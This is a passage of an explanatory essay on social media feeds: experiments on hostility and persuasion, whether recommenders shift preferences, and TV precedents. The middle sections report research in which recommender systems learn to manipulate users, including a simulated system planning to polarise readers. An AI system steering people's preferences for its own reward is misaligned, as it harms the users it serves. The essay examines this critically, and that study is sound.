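This trial can't isolate the effect of feed ranking, because the block removed Instagram and TikTok along with email, maps, news sites and games. A person who kept every app but switched to chronological feeds might have gained nothing. Participants also knew exactly what had changed and probably expected to benefit, which matters more for questions about mood than for an attention test.

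People may benefit without cutting off access completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports a German experiment in which people either gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less a day, or carried on as usual. Life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved in the first two groups, and four months later the improvements were stronger among those who had only cut down.

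### Averages and individuals

Castelo and colleagues also reported that 91% of participants improved on at least one of attention, mental health and well-being. This doesn't show that the block helped almost everyone, because people's scores go up and down between tests anyway. If each of three independent scores had an even chance of rising, 87.5% of people would improve on at least one without the block.

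Nobody can use two versions of a feed over the same weeks, so researchers can only compare groups and can't observe the feed's effect on any one participant. An average fall in hostility of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed by that amount. It could also mean that 3 people in 100 changed by a full standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to its least hostile sixth, while the other 97 didn't change. A feed could also make some people much angrier and others much calmer, yet have an average effect near zero.

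Comparing subgroups can reveal some of this. In the 2026 toxicity study, hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.21 standard deviations among people who mostly used Twitter, 0.17 among those who mostly used Facebook, and 0.01 among those who mostly used Reddit. The increase was 0.19 for Democrats, 0.16 for Republicans, and 0.03 for independents. Each subgroup contains only part of a sample of 664, so the exact figures are uncertain. Piccardi and colleagues looked for similar differences in the effect on partisan feelings, including between the parties, and found no significant ones.

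The same toxicity study gives another hint that effects differ from person to person. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by 0.15 standard deviations, the share above any one cutoff would rise by at most 6 percentage points. The difference is probably due in part to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues counting anyone above the cutoff on either of two scales, but a minority may also have become much worse.

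Comparing subgroups helps only if researchers know which ones to look at. These studies included only adults, and they would probably miss it if a feed seriously harmed one teenager in a hundred for reasons unrelated to age, sex or politics.

### Changing every feed at once

An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged. That person's friends still write for the old ranking, and so do the journalists, politicians and full-time creators whose posts fill the feed. When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, these people have a reason to write differently.

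What users see can also change what they post. In the 2025 study of toxic content, people who saw less abuse wrote posts that were on average 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. Their friends would then have seen slightly kinder posts. In an experiment, most of those friends aren't participants, so nobody measures the benefit to them, and any who are in the control group make the filter look less effective than it was.

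Feelings also spread from person to person. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain as a natural experiment on millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional tone of people's posts and that of their friends' posts in cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, it affected one or two others through the network.

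For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce hostility by more than their experiment did. They can't say by how much, and some effects would shrink. Facebook use fell when toxic posts were hidden, probably in part because people moved to sites that still had them. If every site hid such posts, people would have less reason to leave. Creators might also learn to write posts that a new ranking counts as constructive but that are just as hostile. Comparing whole countries or platforms would help, but they differ in so many other ways that researchers could rarely be sure the ranking caused the difference in hostility.

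### "A mind-control ray"

The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow thinks critics have overestimated how well platforms can persuade people. His *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) responds to the business professor Shoshana Zuboff, who argues that technology companies combine personal data with machine learning to shape people's behaviour. Doctorow notes that these companies sell their ability to persuade to advertisers, so they have good reason to exaggerate it. He thinks critics ended up describing "a mind-control ray out of a 1950s comic book" because they believed the companies' sales literature, even though they distrust everything else the companies say.

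The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Doctorow advises, published a short version of the argument, *Monopolies, Not Mind Control* (2020). It adds that the billions advertisers spend don't prove the ads work, since business leaders have often believed things that turned out to be false. On his blog, Pluralistic, Doctorow gives the example of Procter & Gamble, which cut $100 million a year from its online advertising and saw no drop in sales. This suggests the ads it cut were a waste of money. But almost everyone already knows the company's brands, so a small firm with a new product might have had a different result.

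The feed experiments are a better test because researchers measured the effects themselves instead of relying on sales claims, and several teams worked without the platforms' cooperation. On persuasion, the results mostly favour Doctorow. Removing nine in ten hostile posts from someone's feed for a week made them about two degrees warmer toward their opponents. The main evidence against him is the experiment on X that shifted people's opinions, but it didn't change their feelings about the other party.

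Doctorow's objection does much less to weaken the claim that feeds direct attention. Switching off the ranking substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, and few people noticed when an extension removed most of one kind of post from X. Doctorow doesn't deny this sort of influence, and writes that computer networks still find vulnerable people and lead them through ever more extreme ideas and communities.

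He attributes the companies' power to their dominance. In a summary that Boing Boing (2020) reprinted, he says that if the company with a monopoly on search gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they have nowhere else to look. That fits the experiments fairly well, since a company that decides what people see can influence them without being especially persuasive.

The experiments also didn't test whether a feed could persuade people by using their personal data to push one opinion for months. The companies rank posts to increase engagement, and the researchers mostly ranked them to reduce hostility. The small effects on opinion were therefore side effects, and a company that set out to change minds might have a larger effect.

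## Can a feed change what a person wants?

Companies tune their feeds to raise engagement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that the software may learn to change what users want, even though companies don't intend this, because users may click more once their wants have changed.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by what a system has shown them. If feeds cause such shifts, it is harder to judge whether feeds serve people's goals. A company could ask its users what they want and act on their honest, considered answers, but its own feed may have shaped those answers.

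### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says that software rewarded for clicks can get some by showing people what they already like, but can get more by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the main passage.

Suppose two users would each click on half of all posts. One clicks on every post about trains and nothing else, while the other's clicks follow no pattern. The software can fill the first user's feed with posts about trains and get ten clicks out of ten, but it will get only about five from the second. It would therefore get more clicks if it made the second user more predictable. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software can get more clicks by making people more extreme.

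In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that such software will learn "to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He adds that this may be contributing to polarisation in many countries. The book goes further and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

For this to happen, the software only needs data in which certain sequences of posts come before a rise in clicks. It doesn't need to understand minds. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from Russell's passage and compares the problem to the observer effect, in which measuring something changes it.

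The argument holds only if the system counts the user's future reactions as well as the next one. X's published ranking score adds up predicted reactions to a single post, and none of the published weights covers how that post might change the user's reactions next month. Researchers call a system that ignores the future "myopic".

Some companies do train software to look further ahead, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a growing trend and mentions work by YouTube and Meta. A reply to the forum post adds that Facebook has experimented with the method for its notifications.

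### Ten sessions of outrage

An invented example shows why looking ahead matters. A user clicks on 6 of the 10 posts in each session when her feed is varied. If the feed switches to outrage, she dislikes it and clicks on only 4 of 10 for the first ten sessions. By the eleventh, she has acquired a taste for it, and she clicks on 9 of 10 from then on.

| Sessions so far | Total clicks, varied feed | Total clicks, outrage feed |
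|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 16 | 96 | 94 |
| 17 | 102 | 103 |
| 40 | 240 | 310 |

A system that counts only the next session's clicks never starts showing outrage, because it would get 4 clicks with outrage and 6 without. A system that counts clicks over the next 17 or more sessions does start. The outrage feed gets 2 fewer clicks a session for the first ten sessions but 3 more a session after that, so its total is higher by the 17th session.

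Many systems optimize for clicks over an unlimited future but give later clicks less weight. In this example, outrage yields a higher weighted total if each session's clicks count for more than about 91% as much as those of the session before.

The same arithmetic applies to A/B tests. If the user opens the app once a day, the outrage feed gets 76 clicks in a two-week test and the varied feed gets 84, so the company rejects the outrage feed. In a 30-day test, the outrage feed gets 220 clicks and the varied feed gets 180, so the company adopts the outrage feed. Longer tests protect users from misleading titles, which people soon tire of, but here the longer test favours the feed that changes what the user wants.

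If more than about 26% of users quit for good after the ten bad sessions, the outrage feed gets fewer clicks over 40 sessions than the varied one.

According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell says, but it is doubtful that this is happening now. Changing people is difficult, and the gain might be tiny compared with random variation and the gains from showing people what they already like. In the example, outrage raises clicks by 29% over 40 sessions, which software would easily detect. If the true gain were 1% and took months to appear, the software would have great difficulty tracing it to the posts that caused it.

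### Simulated users

Researchers have tested parts of the argument on simulated users, whose reactions the researchers write themselves. These studies can show what software will learn if people react in a certain way, but not whether people really react that way.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether making a system myopic is enough to prevent the problem, using a simple game in which a program chooses each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating loses the program half a point immediately and gains it a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary myopic programs almost never did.

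The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs cooperated, even though each was still set to ignore the future. A program that cooperates in every round scores half a point more per round than one that never does, so the second layer tended to copy the cooperators.

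A company does something similar when it chooses its feed with A/B tests that last for weeks. Krueger and colleagues didn't study companies, so this is only an analogy. But it suggests that a feed could come to change people's preferences even if its ranking score covers only the next reaction.

They also simulated a news service. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and those who liked the top article became more likely to return. Users' interests were therefore certain to change, but the second layer made them change faster and further. The audience also tended to shrink to a single type of user after a few hundred steps, because the others had stopped coming. A real platform's audience could become more extreme in the same way, even if no user's views changed.

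In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system designed to look ahead. They define a system as exploiting "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

Their system recommended 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Whenever the system showed these users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side. The researchers based this rule on studies of real social media users, but simplified it heavily.

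The system learned a plan with three phases. It first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on these. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way of polarising the centrist user, so it mostly recommended what that user already liked.

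A much cruder method earned about as many clicks. It chose articles at random for the first third of the run and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept learning to polarise users when it could have done about as well without planning to polarise them. But the result also suggests that a company might lose little by using the simpler method.

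Carroll, Russell and colleagues looked for a way to detect preference shifts before a company releases a new ranking. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to simulate how users' preferences would change under the new ranking. They then calculated how much the chosen items would have been worth to the same users if their preferences had never changed, and if they had instead developed the "natural" preferences that would come from a feed of random items.

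The table shows their results for three rankings. The last ranking loses points for choosing items that users would not have valued under their starting or natural preferences.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic ranking | Ranking that looks ahead | Ranking that looks ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
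| Their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ranking that looked ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items with slightly negative value by users' original standards. Adding the penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

They also say they designed the simulation so that a system that looks ahead would gain by changing people. When they published, nobody had measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence of this kind happens in practice.

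A feed can also shift preferences without looking ahead. The myopic ranking pushed simulated users in the same direction as the ranking that looks ahead, but less far. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Facebook assume that when people respond well to something, they come to like it a little more. The feed then shows them more of it, which makes them like it more, and in the model their preferences never stabilize.

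The Facebook team also ran an experiment on a real video platform. They identified people who regularly saw many videos with borderline nudity, and ranked those videos lower for them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the ranking had been showing these people more of the videos than they wanted, though it doesn't show that anyone's taste had drifted. It also shows that correcting a feed doesn't always reduce engagement.

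### The viewer's taste and YouTube's push

Critics of YouTube popularised the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead a viewer to more and more extreme videos. The idea is hard to test, because a record of someone watching far-right videos doesn't show whether recommendations led the viewer to them or the viewer went looking for them.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right channels, and had four accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed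 YouTube's recommendations. One took the first video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar, and the third chose at random from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was largest for the people who watched the most far-right material. Those people had been choosing more extreme videos than YouTube recommended to them.

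The researchers also had accounts switch from far-right videos to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the account had watched far-right videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts that had watched those videos for longer.

These results are evidence against the rabbit hole, at least since YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. They are weaker evidence on whether recommendations change people's preferences, because an automated account has no preferences to change. The method treats whatever the real person chose as that person's own taste, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form it. If YouTube had made someone more extreme in 2017, the study would record a person with extreme tastes whom YouTube was now moderating.

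In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change viewers' attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and controlled what it recommended, so that some participants got the increasingly one-sided videos that critics describe. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes.

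But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In the invented example, a researcher who stopped after one session would find that the user still disliked outrage. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges practical limits to how small an effect academic experiments can detect. The experiments make it unlikely that one evening of slanted videos radicalises the average viewer, but they can't rule out a slow change over years.

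### Switching X's ranking on

The best evidence of a longer-lasting change comes from Zhuravskaya's experiment on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. About three-quarters of the participants already used the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds.

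Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the ranked feed were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41% compared with 33%). On an index of all the political questions, the ranked feed moved people 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

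Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used ranked feeds for years. Years of use would not necessarily have a proportionally larger effect, because most of the change may happen early.

The researchers also recorded what the two feeds contained. Posts labelled conservative were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and posts labelled liberal were 3% more likely. Political activists' posts appeared there 27% more often, and news organisations' posts appeared 58% less often.

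People who moved to the ranked feed also began to follow different accounts. About 12% of them followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Because of these choices, the ranking would still have affected what they saw if they had switched back to the chronological feed. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

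The evidence that the effects last is indirect, and press coverage has overstated it. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the effects endure after the ranking is removed, but Gauthier and colleagues did not turn the ranked feed on for anyone, then off, and measure their views again. They infer persistence from people who started on the ranked feed. Seven weeks on the chronological feed did not change these people's political views or lead them to follow noticeably different accounts. This group was three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so the researchers would probably have detected an equal shift in the opposite direction.

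The inference is reasonable, but differences between the users could also explain the result. People who choose a chronological feed may, for example, want more control over what they see than people who accept the default, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics and got similar results, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

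The experiment doesn't confirm Russell's argument either. He expects software to make people more extreme because extreme people are more predictable, but the ranked feed had no effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. There is also no sign that X's ranking chose posts for their effect on users' later clicks. It may have promoted posts that attract a lot of engagement, which in 2023 were often from conservative activists, and changed some readers' views as a side effect. To test Russell's argument directly, someone would have to give some real people a myopic ranking and others one that looks ahead, and compare how their preferences change.

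Even the newly followed accounts are ambiguous evidence. The forum post distinguishes between changing what people want and introducing them to something they would have wanted all along. Someone who follows an activist she had never heard of may have acquired a new taste or found someone she would always have liked, and her list of followed accounts would look the same either way.

### Piano lessons

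Preferences change all the time, often for the better. A teacher who makes a pupil love algebra has changed what the pupil wants, and friends pass on their tastes in music without giving reasons.

The outrage example could describe piano lessons if its labels were changed. A pupil enjoys four minutes in every ten of the first ten lessons, which are mostly scales, and nine in every ten after that. The teacher planned this, and she meets Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering because she wouldn't assign scales if they didn't affect what the pupil could later enjoy. Their definition covers influence that depends on changing someone, whether or not the change is bad.

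Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't help much either, because by that standard anyone who has learned to like something has been harmed. Carroll and colleagues recognise this and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A feed that relied on an old model of her preferences would keep leaving out what she now wants to read.

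The comparison with "natural" preferences is meant to solve this problem. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would know what someone would come to want if they could see everything and take it all in. Since nobody can, they use a feed of random items instead. But a random selection of posts on X would still reflect what people write to do well in X's ranking, and hardly anyone develops their tastes by sampling at random. Carroll and colleagues use the comparison both to flag suspicious changes and to train the ranking with the penalty, and they accept that it will sometimes count against a harmless ranking.

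Another option is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. The pupil would say yes, but so might the user who now enjoys outrage, because acquiring a taste may also lead a person to approve of it. Frankfurt's willing addict is also happy to be addicted.

A better question is whether a person would still endorse the change if she knew what caused it. This is a test of reflective preference that includes the preference's own history. The pupil already knows that history, because she asked for lessons, her teacher explained the scales, and she could have quit. The user opened an app to see what her friends were doing, and nobody told her that ten unpleasant sessions would make her easier to predict. If she read a full account of this and kept her new taste, it would be hard to say that the feed had wronged her much, but if she felt cheated, she would have good reason. The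 test also explains why Krueger and colleagues exempt changes that come from good arguments or evidence, since people can usually learn where those changes came from without wanting to reverse them.

The standard isn't easy to apply. Few people could say how they came by most of their tastes, and some would reject a good one if they learned it began with an advertisement. Russell's list of open questions for his own approach to AI includes how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change.

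The people whose views shifted on X are a hard case. They chose which accounts to follow, and the activists they read presumably gave reasons for their opinions, as a friend might. But the ranked feed showed them far fewer posts from news organisations, so they had less chance to check those reasons. The researchers didn't ask whether they would have kept their new views after learning what the ranking had promoted and left out.

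## Has any company held such influence before?

Williams finds "no good analogue" in history for the hold digital platforms have on attention, outside religion, myth and total propaganda. His examples are Christians who carried a Bible everywhere, Greeks who memorised whole Homeric epics, Buddhists who recited a mantra all day, and totalitarian states. Teachers, friends and newspapers changed what people wanted long before feeds existed, but he considers the problem new in kind as well as in scale.

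Williams's reason is partly historical. For centuries persuasion was a craft, and its practitioners could rarely tell what had worked. He repeats a remark attributed to the department store owner John Wanamaker, that he wasted half his advertising money and didn't know which half. Surveys and viewing diaries gave twentieth-century advertisers a rough idea of who was watching, but seldom showed whether an ad had sold anything.

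The web browser let companies measure individuals. Websites first used cookies, small files kept by the browser, to remember what was in a shopping basket, and soon used them to follow people from one site to another. In 1997 an internet standards body proposed ending this kind of tracking. The proposal panicked the advertising industry, and the cookies stayed in use. Analytics software then gave website managers the same counts of clicks and minutes that advertisers used.

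Later in the book, Williams considers whether any of this is new. He concedes that radio and television also competed for attention, and that the eighteenth century had a word, "claptrap", for something much like clickbait. He answers that today's persuasion is more powerful and more common than before, changes faster and belongs to fewer people. These are differences of degree, so they support his claim about scale better than his claim about kind. Measurement is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind. A newspaper editor in 1900 couldn't tell which articles a particular reader had finished, or print her a different paper the next day based on that information.

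### Speed humps and Google Maps

In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) explains what continuous measurement adds to older ways of steering people. She starts from the nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the law scholar Cass Sunstein made popular. A nudge changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding anything or making much difference to what they pay. A cafeteria nudges its customers by putting the salad in front of the lasagne. Every customer gets the same nudge, and the salad stays where it is whether or not anyone takes it.

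A speed hump works this way too. Drivers can take it fast if they don't mind the jolt, and it slows an ambulance as much as a car. Yeung contrasts it with Google Maps, which drivers can also ignore. When they do, the app works out a new route from where they are, using live traffic data.

In Yeung's account, any system of control has to gather information, set a standard and change behaviour to meet it. A speed hump gathers no information, and its standard is fixed in the road. Google Maps does all three continuously. Yeung calls such a system a "hypernudge". It keeps rearranging a person's choices in response to what that person does and to trends in the whole population, and the company can keep the data for other purposes. One change at Facebook can also affect millions of users at once, while a speed hump affects only a car or two at a time.

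The description fits a feed well, but in the Google Maps example, constant adjustment helps the driver reach a destination she chose, so it is hard to see the adjustment itself as the problem. Yeung's objection makes more sense if it is about who sets the goal, since she is concerned with software that steers people where the company wants them to go. She doubts that a notice and a consent box are enough to resolve that concern.

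She also calls these techniques extraordinarily powerful, but she infers this from their design. Later feed experiments support her on what people see and how long they stay, but much less on their opinions. Each of a feed's nudges is as ordinary as where a cafeteria puts the salad, because it just places one item above another. But a feed can reorder its items for each user after every action, while a cafeteria can't rearrange its counter for each customer after every bite.

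### A penny a copy

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, makes the best historical case that selling attention is an old business. His book *The Attention Merchants* (2016) starts with Benjamin Day, a printer who launched the *New York Sun* in 1833. Day charged a penny when other New York papers cost six cents. The penny didn't cover his costs, and he made his money by selling his readers' attention to advertisers. He filled the paper with crime stories from the police court. In 1835, the *Sun* ran an invented series about winged people living on the moon and sold more copies than ever.

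Wu then describes the same trade in broadcasting. Many people in early American radio thought advertising had no place in the home, but by about 1930 a toothpaste company was sponsoring *Amos 'n' Andy*, a comedy so popular that cinemas stopped their films to play it. Television had even larger audiences. When Elvis Presley first appeared on *The Ed Sullivan Show* in 1956, more than 80% of people watching television in the United States were watching him. No feed has shown one thing to that large a share of a country at once.

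Broadcasters also measured engagement. From the 1940s, the ratings company Nielsen put meters in a sample of homes to record when the radio was on and which station it was tuned to, and networks dropped programmes that did badly. But the ratings measured audiences as a whole, and any change a network made applied to everybody.

Wu also describes revolts, in which audiences grow tired of a trick or decide that an advertiser has gone too far, and turn away. In the 1950s, the manufacturer Zenith sold an early remote control partly to silence commercials. These revolts give some reason to expect that people will tire of feeds too. But unlike a poster, a feed can respond when people lose interest by showing them something else, often before they notice they are bored.

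Wu still thinks that trading attention for free entertainment has often been a bad bargain. His history weakens the claim that this bargain is new, but it doesn't establish how much harm the bargain does.

### Addicted to radio

Alarm about new media is old too. The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben describes a cycle that has repeated with one medium after another. People worry about a new medium that the young are using, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last medium, and people begin to worry about the next one before the research is finished.

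Orben's account is a good reason to discount alarm as evidence of harm. Parents would probably fear TikTok whether or not it did any harm. But the cycle doesn't show that the earlier fears were wrong, and Orben doesn't claim it does. She complains that researchers are too slow and forget too much. Television is a useful test because researchers have had decades to study its effects.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a Canadian town in a steep valley that had no television signal until 1973. *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2005) summarises a study that compared the town with two similar places nearby. After the signal arrived, people did less sport and went to clubs less, children's reading and creative thinking suffered, and children behaved more aggressively. One town is a very small sample, but other researchers have since applied the same approach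 to whole countries.

### Berlusconi's transmitters

Italian law banned private television until 1976, and then allowed it only locally. Silvio Berlusconi got round the limit with a network of nominally independent stations that showed the same programmes at the same time. He launched it in 1980 and had bought two rival networks by 1984. The group, later called Mediaset, had 1,710 transmitters in 1985, and about half of Italians could receive a good signal. A government decree then lifted the restrictions, and the signal reached 98% of Italians by the end of 1990.

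In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) asked whether places that received Mediaset's channels earlier went on to vote differently. The channels showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and light entertainment, and had no news programmes until 1991, by which time nearly everyone could receive the channels. Berlusconi, who owned Mediaset, had by his own account no plans to enter politics before 1992 or 1993.

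Towns with a good signal might have differed from other towns in other ways, such as being richer. To account for this, the researchers used engineering software to calculate the signal in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities, and what it would have been without mountains or other obstacles. They then compared places in the same electoral district and local labour market. After they adjusted for the obstacle-free signal and the local terrain, the remaining differences in signal depended mostly on whether a hill happened to stand between a town and a transmitter, and weren't related to how the towns had voted in the past.

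In 1994, when Berlusconi first ran for office, his party Forza Italia did about 1 percentage point better in municipalities that had received Mediaset before 1985. The difference lasted for five elections, until 2008. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same municipalities gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo. Durante and colleagues conclude that early exposure had made people more open to populists in general, not just to Berlusconi.

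One point is a small effect, but every municipality had Mediaset by 1990, so the comparison measures only the effect of a few extra years of access. In survey data, the effect was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when Mediaset arrived, who were also the heaviest viewers.

These two groups seem to have changed for different reasons. People who grew up with the channels scored lower on tests of numeracy and literacy as adults, and were less interested in politics. Older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. These explanations are less certain than the effect on votes, because they rest on separate surveys that the researchers had to match to places.

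### Soap operas and smaller families

In Brazil, television seems to have changed how many children people had. Rede Globo, a commercial network that began broadcasting in 1965, had a near monopoly on producing the country's soap operas, or *novelas*, which typically drew 60 to 80 million viewers each. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas shown at peak times between 1965 and 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman could expect to have 5.8 children.

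Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could track births in 3,475 areas as it arrived. A woman's chance of giving birth in any given year fell by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, which is about the same difference as two extra years of schooling. The effect was larger for poorer and less educated women. By age, the drop was 8% for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, but there was no clear effect among younger women. This suggests that women were having their last child earlier rather than waiting longer for their first.

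The evidence suggests that Globo didn't go first to areas where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues found that births didn't fall in an area before the signal arrived, and that a signal in a neighbouring area didn't predict lower fertility. Governments also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so it is unlikely that they chose areas by their birth rates.

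There is some evidence that the stories mattered, not only the hours people spent watching. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas. The fall in fertility in those areas was larger among women close in age to the main characters. When a second network arrived with imported programmes, fertility didn't change.

The effect explains only a small part of the fall in Brazil's fertility. If it were the same at every age from 15 to 49, a drop of 0.6 percentage points a year would add up to about 0.2 fewer births per woman. The average fell by 2.9 births per woman between 1970 and 1991.

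This is still a preference shift of the kind Russell worries about, and Globo managed it without data on any individual viewer. Globo doesn't seem to have planned to reduce births. Several of the writers had fallen out with the military government and used their plots to promote new ideas, including women's independence, while the government wanted to populate remote areas and had no policy to limit births. The shift is also hard to call harmful. Nobody asked the women, but many of them might have been pleased to learn that a soap opera had shown them another way to live.

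### The uncomfortable chair

Television also seems to have produced the overuse that economists now measure on phones. Frey and colleagues explain that television is easy to overuse because watching it takes one press of a button, and most of the harm comes later, as tiredness the next morning or friendships that fade. Going to the theatre requires dressing, buying a ticket and leaving the house, and playing tennis requires finding a partner.

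People used to spend as long watching television as they now spend on social media. In 1995 the average American watched for about two and a quarter hours a day, according to diary studies. Ratings companies, which also count sets that are on while someone cooks, put the figure for 2002 at nearly four hours. Between 1965 and 1995, American adults gained 6.2 hours of leisure a week and spent six more hours a week watching television.

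How much people said they enjoyed television depended on how researchers asked. In a 1985 study, Americans who rated their activities in a time diary gave television 7.8 out of 10, a little above average. When surveys asked people in general terms how much they enjoyed it, they gave it 5.9 in 1975 and 4.8 in 1995, well below most other ways of spending free time. Frey and colleagues warn that some people may have been embarrassed to admit they liked it.

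*An Important Consumption Activity* describes people who lock the television in a cupboard or put an uncomfortable chair in front of it. These are commitment devices, like the limits in the phone experiment. The paper also reports that people who watch less than half an hour a day are the most satisfied with their lives, and those who watch more than two and a half hours are the least satisfied. But an earlier German study, which Frey and colleagues cite, found that moderate viewers were more satisfied than people who didn't watch at all.

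Comparisons like these can't show what causes what, because unhappy people may simply watch more. Frey and colleagues tried to address this by checking which heavy viewers were less satisfied. They found the link mainly among people whose time was valuable, such as those who could choose their own working hours and might have been earning money instead. They found no negative effect among retired and unemployed people. This pattern fits a self-control problem, since retired and unemployed people give up less when they watch for an extra hour. But an unhappy person who sets her own hours also has more freedom to watch television, so the pattern doesn't settle which causes which.

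The same economists later tried another approach. Benesch, Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *TV Channels, Self-Control and Happiness*, asked whether more channels make people better off. They should, if viewers choose sensibly, because anyone who doesn't want the new channels can ignore them. In the researchers' model, a viewer with a self-control problem gives tomorrow's costs too little weight when deciding whether to go on watching. An invented example shows how more choice can then do harm:

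| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment with few channels | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Enjoyment with many channels | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost the next day | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the viewer counts only half of what she will lose the next day by watching. With few channels, she stops after two hours, because a third would gain her 1 and seem to lose her 2. She gains 8 and loses 2, so she is 6 better off. With many channels, the third and fourth hours each gain her 2.5 and still seem to lose her only 2, so she watches for four hours. She gains 15 and loses 10, which leaves her 5 better off, though she enjoys every hour more than she did with few channels. If she had stopped after two hours, she would have been 8 better off.

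Data on more than 125,000 people in 76 national samples fit this prediction. Where more channels were available, heavy viewers were less satisfied with their lives. Benesch and colleagues ruled out some other explanations but not all. For example, unhappy people may be drawn to television more strongly when more channels are available.

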